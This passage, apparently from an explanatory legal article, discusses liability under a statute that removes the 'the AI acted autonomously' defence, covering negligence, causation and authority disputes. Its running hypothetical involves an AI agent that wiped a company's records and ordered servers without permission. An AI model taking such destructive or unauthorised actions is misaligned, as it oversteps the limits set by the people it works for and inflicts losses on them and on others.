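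The statute removes one defence but does not make anybody automatically liable. The company that lost its records still has to prove its case, normally by showing that the firm was careless in how it chose, instructed or supervised the agent. Baker McKenzie notes that the firm can dispute causation, or argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. For example, if the firm showed that the agent's developer had released a faulty update the night before, a jury might divide liability for the $60,000 between the firm and the developer.

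It is less clear whether a seller could use the statute in a dispute over authority. The fourth seller might argue that "our agent had no permission to order servers" amounts to saying that the AI acted autonomously. A court should probably reject that argument, because the firm is disputing whether it agreed to buy anything, not who caused an injury. The seller also faces the general rule that carelessness claims don't cover purely financial losses, which has exceptions such as the one for careless false statements that helped Moffatt against Air Canada. Without an exception, the company whose records the agent wiped has a much better claim than a seller who only lost $7,000 on a resale.
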